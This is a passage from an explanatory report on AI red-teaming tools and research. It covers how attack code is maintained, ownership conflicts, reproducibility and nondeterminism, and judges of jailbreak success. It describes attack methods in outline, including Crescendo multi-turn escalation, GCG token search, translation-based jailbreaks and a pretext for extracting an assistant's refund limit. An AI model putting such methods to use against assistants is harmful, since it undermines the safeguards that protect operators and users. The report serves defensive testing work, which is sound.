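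Those who stay have little reason to maintain old code. A published paper is still a research group's most valued output, according to *Improving Software Engineering in Biostatistics* (2023), and *Elevating the Role of Software as a Product of the Research Enterprise* (2019) reports that astronomers find it hard to get credit for software when they apply for tenure. Maintenance also takes time away from the next paper, which *Infrastructure Engineering* (2024) describes as a direct conflict with a successful academic career. It cites a small study in which development of much research software stopped soon after publication.

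None of this evidence is specific to AI attacks, and several of the papers are appeals for more jobs and money for people who write research software. But a much larger study, *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025), found that the 18,247 scientific projects it followed lasted longer than comparable open-source projects outside science. It counted a project as abandoned after six months without changes. Having an academic among the core developers raised the rate of abandonment by only about 8%.

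The software's purpose mattered much more. Within a 15-year window, code written for a particular publication survived 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.4 years for infrastructure that many scientists share. After adjustment for size, age and other differences, infrastructure had about a 45% lower rate of abandonment.

Even 3.9 years is too optimistic for typical paper code, because Malviya Thakur and colleagues excluded small or barely active repositories. When they applied the same filter to 227,820 machine-learning projects listed on Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their repositories, fewer than 4% passed. Academics can evidently maintain software for years when many people depend on it, but most paper code never gains that many users.

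### When unmaintained code is good enough

Some attack code stays research code because it only had to support a paper, not because anyone was negligent. Suppose a doctoral student discovers that chatbots will answer dangerous questions phrased as museum captions. She tests three models, publishes the result and releases a 200-line script. The script is good enough if other researchers can use it to see exactly what she did and check her numbers. Conferences judge code by a similar standard. Under the rules published by secartifacts, a website about artifact evaluation at security conferences, code earns the "functional" badge if it meets the expectations set by the paper, even if it doesn't work on next year's models or on anyone else's chatbot.

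If she spent another three months adding tests, documentation and support for other models, the time might be wasted. Model providers could train their systems to refuse the museum trick before she finished. Even if the trick kept working, her code might attract few users, as most papers do. It makes more sense for hundreds of researchers to release rough scripts and for somebody to rebuild the few that prove useful. Chu and colleagues worry that publicly grading code could put unfair pressure on small teams without engineers.

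This defence doesn't excuse the most common faults, though, because they take little work to avoid. Recording each library's version or replacing a hard-coded path with a setting takes minutes. Chu and colleagues recommend both, along with a small example that users can run to check their installation, which 38 of the 42 survey respondents wanted. These steps would let the next person start with the software that the author used, although the code could still stop working if a provider withdraws the model it calls.

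The defence is also much weaker for benchmarks, because they exist to support claims in other people's papers, while an attack paper's code supports that paper's own claims. Benchmark authors who don't intend to maintain their code should at least say so and list the last version of each library it worked with.

The defence fails for any research code once someone bases a safety claim on that code. The shop might hire a consultant who downloads the student's script a year later, patches it until it runs and reports that none of 500 attacks got through. If the shop then tells its customers that the assistant is safe, it is making an unsupported claim, because the assistant may have resisted the attacks or the patch may have broken them. The student never claimed that her script could settle this, and her paper's results are unaffected.

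Code can also run without errors and still give the wrong answer. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, studied code from research that uses language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. In 30 cases, Chen ran the released check on software in which the vulnerability had been repaired. The check should have found nothing, but in 20 cases it still gave the signal that was supposed to prove the vulnerability. These results are exploratory and concern ordinary software flaws, but they give the consultant good reason to try the script on a chatbot known to be vulnerable and on one known to resist before believing the script's results.

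Language models may make old attack code easier to repair. The researchers who retested the 97 badged artifacts were allowed to ask AI systems for help, although 19 of their 62 candidates still didn't run within the hour. Easier repairs would let more people use the code, but wouldn't make their results comparable. If ten companies each ask an AI system to fix the same benchmark, they may end up with ten slightly different versions and no record of the differences.

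It would be better for one person to make the repair and share it. *Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) proposes freezing the version behind a paper, so that readers can still check the original results, while other researchers maintain newer versions that link back to it. The student could then move on to her next project without leaving every later user to repair the script alone. But this works only if someone has the time, and usually the salary, to take over.

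## Which AI red-teaming tools are maintained, and who pays

Code released with a paper often has no maintainer, but a smaller group of open-source tools is much better maintained. The data below on eight of the best-known tools come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them from GitHub on 9 November 2026. A commit is a saved change to the code.

| Tool | Owner | Licence | Latest release on GitHub | Last commit |
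|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1, 25 Oct 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1, 16 Oct 2026 | 6 Nov 2026 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9, 5 Nov 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | giskard-agents 1.0.6, 25 Oct 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.1.0, 4 Sep 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288, 7 Nov 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 |
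| DeepTeam | Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.9, 12 Nov 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | MIT | 0.1.35, 27 Oct 2025 | 2 Jun 2026 |

Six of the eight tools had a release in the previous ten weeks and a commit in the previous week. The index also lists FuzzyAI and promptmap, which have never had a release on GitHub. FuzzyAI's last commit was in February 2026 and promptmap's was in December 2025. The index leaves out HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark.

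The open-source AI red-teaming tools that a security team is likely to hear about are therefore no longer mostly research repositories. Most attack code probably still is in research repositories, though. Chu and colleagues' control papers alone had 168 public repositories, while the index covers only ten open-source tools, chosen because someone thought them worth comparing.

A release date can also be misleading. DeepTeam's latest GitHub release, titled *First Stable Release*, is a year old, but its developers have made at least 237 commits since. Anyone who installs that release misses those changes. AgentDojo has also gone a year without a release, but this matters less for a benchmark.

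### Repairs, breakages and promises

The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for Inspect illustrates what maintenance involves. In October 2026, the developers repaired connections that had failed with new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's Python libraries. They also restored access to Perplexity's models after the company moved them to a different interface, and added support for new models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Many of the research benchmarks stopped running after similar outside changes because nobody updated them.

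Frequent releases can break users' own tests, however. The institute published at least eleven versions of Inspect that month, and four of them listed breaking changes, which may force users to alter their code. One dropped support for Python 3.10. Another changed the order in which some tests send text and images to a model, and the developers warned that scores might shift. A team that wants to compare this month's score with last month's therefore has to record which version it used and keep using it. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), a package listing, still classes Inspect as beta software.

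Microsoft promises more for PyRIT. According to its *Release process*, a checklist for the maintainers, code that works with version 1.1 should also work with version 1.2, and a feature due for removal usually stays for two more minor versions. Before each release, the maintainers install the finished package in a clean environment and run examples that the automated tests skip. They also check that the release doesn't break other Microsoft teams' products that depend on PyRIT. They can publish a fix for a serious fault in the latest release without including unfinished changes. The process doesn't include long-term support, which would commit Microsoft to fixing an old version for years.

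The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone copy, change and sell the code, but they disclaim any warranty and don't oblige the developers to maintain it.

### How garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Inspect work

garak is the closest of the four to a conventional scanner. By default, garak runs every probe it has and asks for ten replies to each prompt. A connector for web services lets the shop test its whole support assistant instead of the bare model. Cankurt, in *Garak*, lists two additions in version 0.15.0: GOAT, in which one language model attacks another over several turns, and Agent-breaker, which tests the tools available to an agent.

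Of the seven requirements for a dependable tool, garak meets integration best. It runs from the command line and writes logs that other software can read, and NVIDIA packages it for use with NeMo Evaluator, the company's software for testing models. It partly meets the requirement for maintained releases, since its versions are numbered and frequent but still below 1.0, which conventionally marks the first stable version. It also partly meets the requirement for correct and repeatable runs. Developers can test a new probe on a dummy target that always returns an empty reply, which catches crashes but not a probe that carries out the wrong attack. Garak's developers have measured the errors of some detectors but not all.

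garak's attack content is uneven. Alongside the newer probes, version 0.15.0 still had a prototype whose attacking model is a version of GPT-2, from 2019, and which can only try to provoke toxic language. The pass mark in its instructions is crude, because a single bad reply is enough for a FAIL. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand replies and a probe collects 840 of them, the model has about a 57% chance of failing.

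Microsoft's *PyRIT* suits a security team that writes its own tests, though it also includes a graphical interface for people who attack by hand. To attack the shop's refund limit, an operator chooses a target, an attack strategy and a scorer, which is PyRIT's name for a judge. Components called converters can alter each message on the way, for example by translating it. In Crescendo, one of the ready-made strategies, an attacking model begins with an innocent question and moves towards the goal over several turns. The attack ends as soon as the scorer returns "true" (Microsoft, 2026), so a mistaken "true" can end an attack that would have succeeded a few turns later.

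PyRIT meets the requirement for maintained releases. It partly meets the requirement for measured detection errors, because Microsoft compares PyRIT's scorers with human judgements and *Scorer metrics* explains how to read the results. Integration and pass marks come largely from RAMPART, a separate testing tool that Microsoft built on PyRIT. The evidence that PyRIT runs attacks correctly is weaker, because Microsoft's release tests show that the attacks execute but not that they are as effective as the originals.

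According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, PyRIT tests how a model responds to manipulation, but doesn't itself run agents or check whether the surrounding system enforces its permissions. If an attack persuades the shop's assistant to promise a refund, the operator still has to check whether any money left the account. Microsoft lets people report vulnerabilities in PyRIT privately, but the files for version 1.2.1 came without provenance metadata, a verifiable record of where a package was built. PyRIT often handles passwords and access keys for the systems it attacks, so a tampered copy could do serious damage.

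To use Promptfoo, the operator first describes what the application being tested is for. Plugins write attacks to suit that purpose, and each plugin targets a particular kind of fault. Other components disguise the attacks or spread them over several turns, and a language model judges the replies against written criteria. The same configuration can hold ordinary quality tests, such as whether the assistant gives the right delivery date.

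Promptfoo is the strongest of the four on integration because developers can run it alongside their other tests whenever they change the application. Its attack content is also easier to keep relevant, as it can write new attacks for a new feature. But two runs may send different prompts unless the team saves and reuses the first set, so Promptfoo only partly meets the requirement for repeatable runs. Users can read the judge's criteria but can't tell from them how often it is wrong. Teams can automate a pass mark but have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Promptfoo's version numbers are still below 1.0, so it also only partly meets the requirement for maintained releases.

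Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models. A test consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset might hold fifty attempts to obtain the refund limit. The solver produces a response to each attempt by calling the model once or letting an agent work with tools, and the scorer acts as the judge. Inspect stores the transcripts, and the UK AI Security Institute documents how to rescore them later. If the shop discovers that its judge overlooked leaks in French, it can rescore the old replies without paying for new ones. Inspect can also calculate clustered standard errors, which measure uncertainty while allowing for related results. An ordinary standard error would ignore the fact that fifty tries at each of ten goals give less information than one try at each of 500 goals.

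These features bring Inspect closest of the four to meeting the requirement for repeatable runs. It also helps greatly with safe operation because it can confine an agent under test to a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Since mid-October, sandboxes that use Docker, a common program for running isolated software, have been unable to write to the host computer's folders by default. Users are largely left to set pass marks and check judges themselves. Inspect's attack content is only partly adequate for red-teaming. The institute offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, maintained in a separate package that had reached version 0.30.0 by late November, but they cover far more than attacks, and many are fixed benchmarks. Inspect fits well into Python projects, but the breaking changes described above count against it for both maintained releases and integration.

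### Evidence of reliability

Promptfoo has about 27,000 GitHub stars and Inspect has about 3,200, but users award stars much as they might bookmark a page, so the counts don't measure reliability. Despite its lower count, Inspect runs many of the UK government's own tests of the most advanced models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Articles constantly recommend garak as an industry standard, according to the tool's home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, but the writers of those articles may never have checked its detectors.

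Recent commits are no better as evidence. Tencent released a new version of AI-Infra-Guard four days before the index collected its data, yet the project warns users not to put its web interface on the public internet because it has no authentication.

A long list of fixes can show that a tool is well maintained, but also that some earlier results may be wrong. An abandoned tool may have just as many faults, with nobody looking for them. In October, the UK AI Security Institute corrected two Inspect scorers that gave a perfect score when the expected answer became empty after processing. It also fixed a fault in the way Inspect ran models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models. Simultaneous requests for different models could all go to the first model requested, so a researcher comparing two models might have tested one of them twice. Later that month, the developers found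 that logged messages could change if an agent edited them afterwards, and that one of Inspect's own tests could not fail.

Maintainers could provide better evidence by running every attack on a vulnerable model and a resistant one before each release and publishing both success rates. They could also run the new version's judge on stored replies from the previous version and explain any changed scores. Microsoft already does part of this by re-evaluating its scorers before every release.

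The shop can test the tool by making a copy of the assistant, adding an instruction to reveal the refund limit to anyone who claims to be doing quality assurance, and scanning the copy. If the tool finds nothing, its clean report on the real assistant is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

### Who pays for the maintenance

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products, maintains PyRIT. By the company's count, the team has used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that PyRIT has over a hundred external contributors. A company that relies on its own tool has a strong reason to fix it, but will put its own needs first. In 2021, Microsoft published an earlier tool, Counterfit, for attacking conventional machine-learning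 systems. Microsoft built PyRIT after finding that Counterfit didn't suit generative AI, and anyone who had organised their testing around Counterfit needed a different tool for chatbots.

NVIDIA pays for much of the work on garak and says it will continue to do so. It says the tool has no home page on the company's site because garak is a "research-led project". So a research project can be well maintained, although NVIDIA doesn't specify in its statement how long the support will last or how many people it covers.

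The UK government pays for Inspect through the AI Security Institute, which released it as open source in May 2024. The institute doesn't sell models, so it has less commercial reason than the other three owners to favour one developer's products. But a future government could cut its budget or give it other work.

Other projects combine free software with a paid service. Giskard has an open-source library and a commercial red-teaming platform, and Promptfoo's community edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month. This can work well for users as long as the company doesn't reserve the most useful attacks or the most accurate judges for paying customers.

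Larger companies have bought or agreed to buy three of the six commercial red-teaming platforms listed in Agent Security Index. Zscaler, a network security company, announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025. Anaconda, which distributes software for Python programmers, announced on 4 August 2026 that it was acquiring Enkrypt AI. CrowdStrike, another security company, signed a definitive agreement on 3 November 2026 to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed when the index was last updated on 9 November.

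A tool's owner can have a conflict of interest even if it isn't developing a leading model. Enkrypt AI sells both red-teaming and guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model. A company that sells both profits when its tests find attacks that its filters can stop, and has less reason to publicise attacks that get through. A customer would be wise to test the filters with somebody else's attacks, although this conflict isn't evidence that Enkrypt AI has skewed its tests.

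### When a model developer owns the test

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to create and run AI agents. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported that the terms were undisclosed. Promptfoo had grown to 23 people, and its founders said that more than 350,000 developers had used its tool, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

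OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which customers may use to choose between OpenAI's models and those of Anthropic or Google. In response to worries about this, OpenAI says Promptfoo will stay open source under its current licence. Webster and D'Angelo add in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool will continue to work with "any AI model or application" and to support a diverse range of providers. OpenAI has kept its licence promise so far. Promptfoo's repository describes the project as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, and its developers were making changes daily in November.

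TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*, a newsletter from a company that sells AI agents, objects to the purchase, saying developers adopted Promptfoo because it "belonged to nobody". It notes that OpenAI had announced no separation between the people who run the open-source project and those who build its commercial platform. It also claims that Promptfoo's default judge for red-teaming runs on GPT-5, an OpenAI model.

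OpenAI's assurances cover the licence and the choice of models, but a tool could support every provider and still be unfair. Its developers might spend more time on attacks that work against rivals. If they learned of a weakness in an OpenAI model, they might wait for the company to fix it before adding the attack, without giving competitors the same warning. If the judge and target models come from the same developer, they may also apply similar standards for acceptable answers, so that the judge passes a reply that an outsider would call harmful. All of this could happen without bad faith, and the sources don't show that any of it has.

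There are good arguments on the other side. Anyone can read Promptfoo's code, replace the judge and add attacks that OpenAI has left out. OpenAI also needs its agents to be secure, so it gains from a tool that finds their faults. Webster and D'Angelo expect access to OpenAI's research to improve their tests, which is plausible, since people who know how a model works may find weaknesses that outsiders miss. The other company-owned tools aren't neutral either, because Microsoft and NVIDIA also develop models.

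Open code lets users test whether a judge treats two providers differently by swapping the names on the same replies, but it doesn't show which attacks the developers decided not to write, so that kind of bias is almost impossible to find. OpenAI could partly address this by publishing the judge's error rate for each provider's replies and letting people outside the company approve new attacks. Until it does something like this, a company choosing between an OpenAI model and a rival should use at least one other tool and a judge from a third developer.

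### What happened to older security tools

Renaud Deraison released Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, as free software in 1998. Tenable, the company he co-founded, closed the source code with version 3 in 2005. It complained that outsiders had contributed little to the scanning engine while competitors used the code in their own products. Other developers built OpenVAS, which still exists, from the last open version. OpenAI could likewise keep its future work on Promptfoo private. The MIT licence would let anyone continue from the existing code, but they would need people to do the work. TinyFish counts 248 contributors to Promptfoo and doubts that a copy of the project could attract them.

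Metasploit is a more encouraging case. Rapid7 bought it in 2009, hired its founder, H.D. Moore, and sold commercial editions while keeping the framework open source. Penetration testers still use the free version seventeen years later. But Rapid7 didn't make the operating systems and servers that Metasploit attacks, so it had much less to lose from a new exploit than OpenAI might have from a new jailbreak.

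ZAP, a scanner for web applications, has survived several changes of sponsor. Simon Bennetts started it in 2010, and for many years it was a flagship project of OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security. It moved to the Linux Foundation in 2023 in search of better funding. Its future depended on finding salaries for its three project leaders, and a year later the security company Checkmarx hired them to work on it full time. The software remained open source.

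OpenSSL had even more trouble finding sponsors, although much of the internet relied on it. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of affected servers. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had only one person working on it full time. Within weeks, companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook pledged millions of dollars to a shared fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for full-time OpenSSL developers.

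The leading AI red-teaming tools have much richer backers than OpenSSL had before Heartbleed, so lack of money is a less immediate threat to them. A shared fund could still help, because no single model developer would control the budget. But its largest contributors would probably be the companies whose models the tools attack, so the fund would need a rule preventing contributors from blocking or delaying attacks on their own products.

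## Making an attack run correctly and run again

A well-funded maintainer can keep a tool running, but the tool can still carry out the wrong attack without producing an error. Suppose the shop's consultant tries a published attack on the support assistant and reports that the assistant revealed the refund limit in 3 of 50 tries. The shop might ask whether the code performs the attack that the paper describes, whether the same test would give the same replies tomorrow, and whether another consultant using different software would also find that the attack works.

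Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Code with a mistake can give the same wrong result every time. A second run that finds only one leak doesn't necessarily contradict the first, because the number of leaks found varies by chance.

The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original code and data, and replicable if the group can obtain it with materials it developed itself.

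### Attacks that nobody could type

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, reports several faults in existing attack code, including one in how software turns text into numbers.

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. A tokenizer might have one token for "refund" and others for "ref" and "und". When someone types "refund", the tokenizer uses the single token. A program with direct access to the model can feed the model the numbers for "ref" and "und" instead, but a customer can't produce that pair by typing.

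Chatbot software uses a chat template to combine the system prompt, the user's messages and the assistant's replies into one text, adding markers to show where each message begins and ends. The tokenizer then processes the whole text, including the markers.

Attacks such as GCG search through tokens instead of letters, so they can arrive at token sequences that no text would produce. Attack tools try to filter these out by converting each candidate to text and back, then discarding it if the tokens have changed. But earlier tools, including HarmBench, checked only the attack string. In the real conversation, the start of the string can merge with the end of the request before it, or the end of the string with the marker after it. The tool may then record a success for an input that nobody could send to a hosted model, since hosted models accept only text.

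The Munich toolbox tokenizes the whole conversation and checks all of it. Its developers compared this with the check in nanoGCG, another implementation of GCG, on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 runs. The older check rejected 54.7% of the candidates and the new one 56.4%, a difference the paper rounds to 2%. That is about four extra rejections in a run of 250 candidates, but 94% of runs had at least one. In the worst cases, 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible to type. The paper doesn't report how many finished attacks were impossible to type, so the 94% figure doesn't show how many earlier successes were false.

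The developers also corrected misplaced spaces and faulty end-of-turn markers. With all these fixes, the attack success rate was up to 28% higher on some models. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't specify whether this means 28 percentage points or 28% of the original rate. If the original rate was 50%, the new one would be 78% on the first reading and 64% on the second. The paper's chart covers only GCG against Llama 2 7B and combines several fixes, so it can't show how much the border check contributed.

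The stricter check goes with a higher success rate, probably because the search no longer wastes effort on strings that change when the tool sends them as text. If so, a team using the older code could have thought its model was safer than it was.

The developers also found models on Hugging Face with chat templates that differed from the model developer's own, and others with the wrong limit on input length, which made the software cut long prompts in the wrong place. A model may respond differently to template markers it didn't see in training, so a test with the wrong template can measure a system that no customer uses. These faults don't necessarily cause an error message. The best protection is to log the exact tokens that reach the model, and to send every finished attack as ordinary text, by the route a customer would use, before counting it as a success.

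### Why temperature zero isn't enough

To write a reply, a model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, the answer is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions, so the order of those additions can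 change the scores.

Batching is the main reason a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last few digits of the scores, and if two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. A common explanation is instead that graphics processors do many sums at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one processor, the result was identical every time.

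The company sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with ordinary chatbot requests. Replies often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, most diverged almost immediately, because the model chooses each new token based on the ones before it.

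Differences in wording between runs matter to a red-teamer mainly when they change the verdict. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, five times each at temperature zero, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of the requests received more than one label. The labelling model caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one Qwen model. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the requests received more than one label.

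These figures probably don't apply equally to all attacks. The requests contained no jailbreaks, and with Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than requests about self-harm. For the same model, a single reply at temperature zero led to the same label as repeated sampling 98.7% of the time. Random variation at temperature zero will therefore rarely change an average over hundreds of requests by much, but it can easily make one saved attack appear to stop working.

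Software faults can cause much larger differences. The Munich developers found that a standard Hugging Face function gave different replies when it processed prompts of unequal length together than when it processed each one alone, and that the differences were too large for rounding to explain. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the replies matched. The toolbox's replacement function raised this to 71%.

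The evidence for that improvement is inconsistent. For the same model, the average number of matching tokens at the start of a reply rose from 7.5 to about 53. If 71% of the replies matched in full, most of them must have been much shorter than the 256 tokens mentioned in the paper. One of the six models, Phi-3-mini, matched for fewer tokens than before. The paper also reports an average improvement of 2.12 times, but the averages in its table give about 2.5.

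Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same script sends the model a slightly different input on a different day. Moving the test to different hardware can also change the replies.

### The price of identical replies

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can remove the effect of batching. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, an approach called batch invariance. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

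Making one reply repeatable can also slow down requests that don't need repeatability. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang, a popular program for serving models, with 11 simultaneous requests. It normally produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when a single request needed a repeatable reply, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. Their alternative generates every reply at full speed, then, for the requests that need repeatability, recalculates the tokens in fixed-size groups. If a token differs, the system goes back to that point and continues from there.

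*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy entries. In the paper's tests, this was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant software. It is inefficient when few requests are running, because most of the work goes into the dummies, but it should suit a red-teaming run with thousands of prompts. The check that replies were identical covered only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per reply. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for repeatability, which holds only while the hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model between processors stay the same.

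Identical replies are most useful for testing the tool itself. If a model otherwise always gives the same replies, and the result changes with a new version of the harness, the new version must have caused the change. Identical replies are less useful for estimating how often the shop's assistant leaks its refund limit. For that, the tester can leave the temperature above zero and give each try its own seed, a number that determines the random choices. The replies can then differ, and the tester can still reproduce each one.

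### When someone else runs the model

Most organizations will use a hosted model, where they control neither the batches nor the software. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, replies differ between requests by default, and a fixed seed makes them "(mostly)" repeatable if all other settings match. OpenAI also returns a fingerprint, a code that identifies the current combination of model and server configuration. OpenAI (2023) expected configuration updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year, and warned that replies could occasionally differ even when it stayed the same. Microsoft, whose service has a similar seed setting, says longer replies are generally less repeatable.

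Even these controls may be disappearing. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the company had marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* say that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 no longer support temperature or two related settings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores these settings if a user sends them, so a tester could request temperature zero and log it even though the setting had no effect.

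Model names help only partly. Anthropic puts a date in identifiers such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" so users can request a particular version instead of the newest one. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the outputs of a pinned version, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, point out that nobody has clearly shown how well this promise holds. Providers also retire old versions, and then no one outside the company can repeat the test.

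### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat studies that used language models for software engineering tasks such as translating code or finding vulnerabilities. They started with 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences, and 69 of the papers used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, only 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. At least four of the 18 relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn.

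The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500, and checked whether the published numbers fell within the range expected to contain 95% of its own results. No study passed on every number, and only two passed on most of them.

Some of the gaps were far too large to be due to chance. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, while the new runs gave between 46% and 55%. The paper hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to choose one, and it's impossible to tell how much of the gap came from a difference in version. In another case, the conclusion changed too. In the original study, a method of adding information to prompts improved summaries of code in three programming languages, but in the new runs it made them worse in two of the three.

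A pass could also mean very little. In one of the more successful studies, a vulnerability detector's precision ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, so a wide range of published figures would have counted as a match.

Siddiq and colleagues checked 640 software-engineering papers and their repositories for signs that the results would be hard to reproduce, but didn't try to repeat the results. Only 13.3% of the papers had no such signs. About 36% had restricted or unclear access to code, data or models, almost as many had missing or incomplete code, and 32% didn't identify the exact versions of what they used. Code problems fell from 44% of papers in 2023 to 31% in 2025. But 41% of the 2025 papers didn't identify exact versions, including half of those with an artifact badge. The trend is uncertain because the papers from 2024 onwards come mostly from three top conferences, while the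 earlier ones come from many venues. A missing version number also doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

Neither study covers attacks, which are harder to repeat because every model provider has a reason to stop a published jailbreak from working. OpenAI has no such reason to make its models worse at translating Python. If an old attack now fails, the provider may have fixed the weakness, the model may have changed for unrelated reasons, or the attack code may have broken. The shop can tell these apart only if somebody kept good records of the original test.

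### A run record for the refund test

This invented example shows what the consultant might store after testing whether someone who claims to be doing quality assurance can extract the refund limit.

| Field | Entry | Can the shop keep it fixed on a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's dated identifier; tested 10 November 2026, 14:05 to 14:19 UTC | Only the name, until the provider retires it |
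| Application | Assistant release 212, with its filters, documents and refund tool | Yes |
| System prompt | Full text, including any date that the software inserts | Yes, apart from anything the provider adds |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 500 tokens per reply | Only those that the provider still supports |
| Seeds | 1 to 50 for the replies, 7 for the attack module's random choices | The attack module's, yes; the replies', partly or not at all |
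| Messages | All 50 conversations in full, with times, errors and server fingerprints | Past messages can't change, but new replies may |
| Code | Inspect 0.3.288, Python 3.12, exact commit of the attack module, version of every library | Yes |
| Judge | Dated identifier, instructions, settings and the verdict on each reply | Yes for a local judge; a hosted one has the same limits as the model |
| Budget | One goal, 50 tries of one message each, two requests sent again after time-outs | Yes |

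The consultant should save the system prompt and messages word for word, because a description such as "a quality-assurance story" could fit hundreds of prompts. If the shop ran the model itself, the record should also include the token numbers, the hardware and the number format of the model's weights. The Munich toolbox saves every token it sends, which would reveal a faulty template or a changed date.

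The budget needs more detail if the attack involves a search. *AdversariaLLM* recommends counting requests, time and computing operations, and separating the effort of finding an attack from the effort of sampling replies to it. An attack string that took 10,000 requests to find and then works on every try poses a different risk from a simple message that works once in 10,000 tries, even if both took the tester about the same effort.

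On a hosted model, the shop can't control the server's software or hardware, other customers' traffic, or how the provider turns messages into tokens. It also can't check that the model behind a name has stayed the same. The saved conversations partly make up for this, because even after the provider retires the model, another person can read the three leaks, confirm that they contain the real refund limit, and apply a better judge to the other 47 replies. But old conversations can't show whether the attack still works.

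To find that out, the shop needs to repeat a small, fixed set of prompts before every major test. These reference runs should include some prompts that succeed about half the time, since their success rate has room to rise or fall. If such a prompt is tried 200 times in each run, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a change of less than ten points could easily be chance. A larger change is a good reason to distrust comparisons with older results.

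The shop should run the same set on an open-weight model stored on its own computer and set to give repeatable replies. If the stored model's replies change, the harness or something else on the shop's computer has changed. If they stay the same and the hosted model's success rate moves by twenty percentage points, the change probably happened at the provider. The shop should then test the assistant again, even if the shop's developers haven't changed it.

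## Checking the judge that decides whether an attack worked

A consultant can run the right attack and log every token but still report the wrong success rate if the judge misclassifies the replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an extreme example involving an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the replies back into English. Across 50 requests and three small models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model. When the researchers read the final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but also no harmful help.

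### Three kinds of judge

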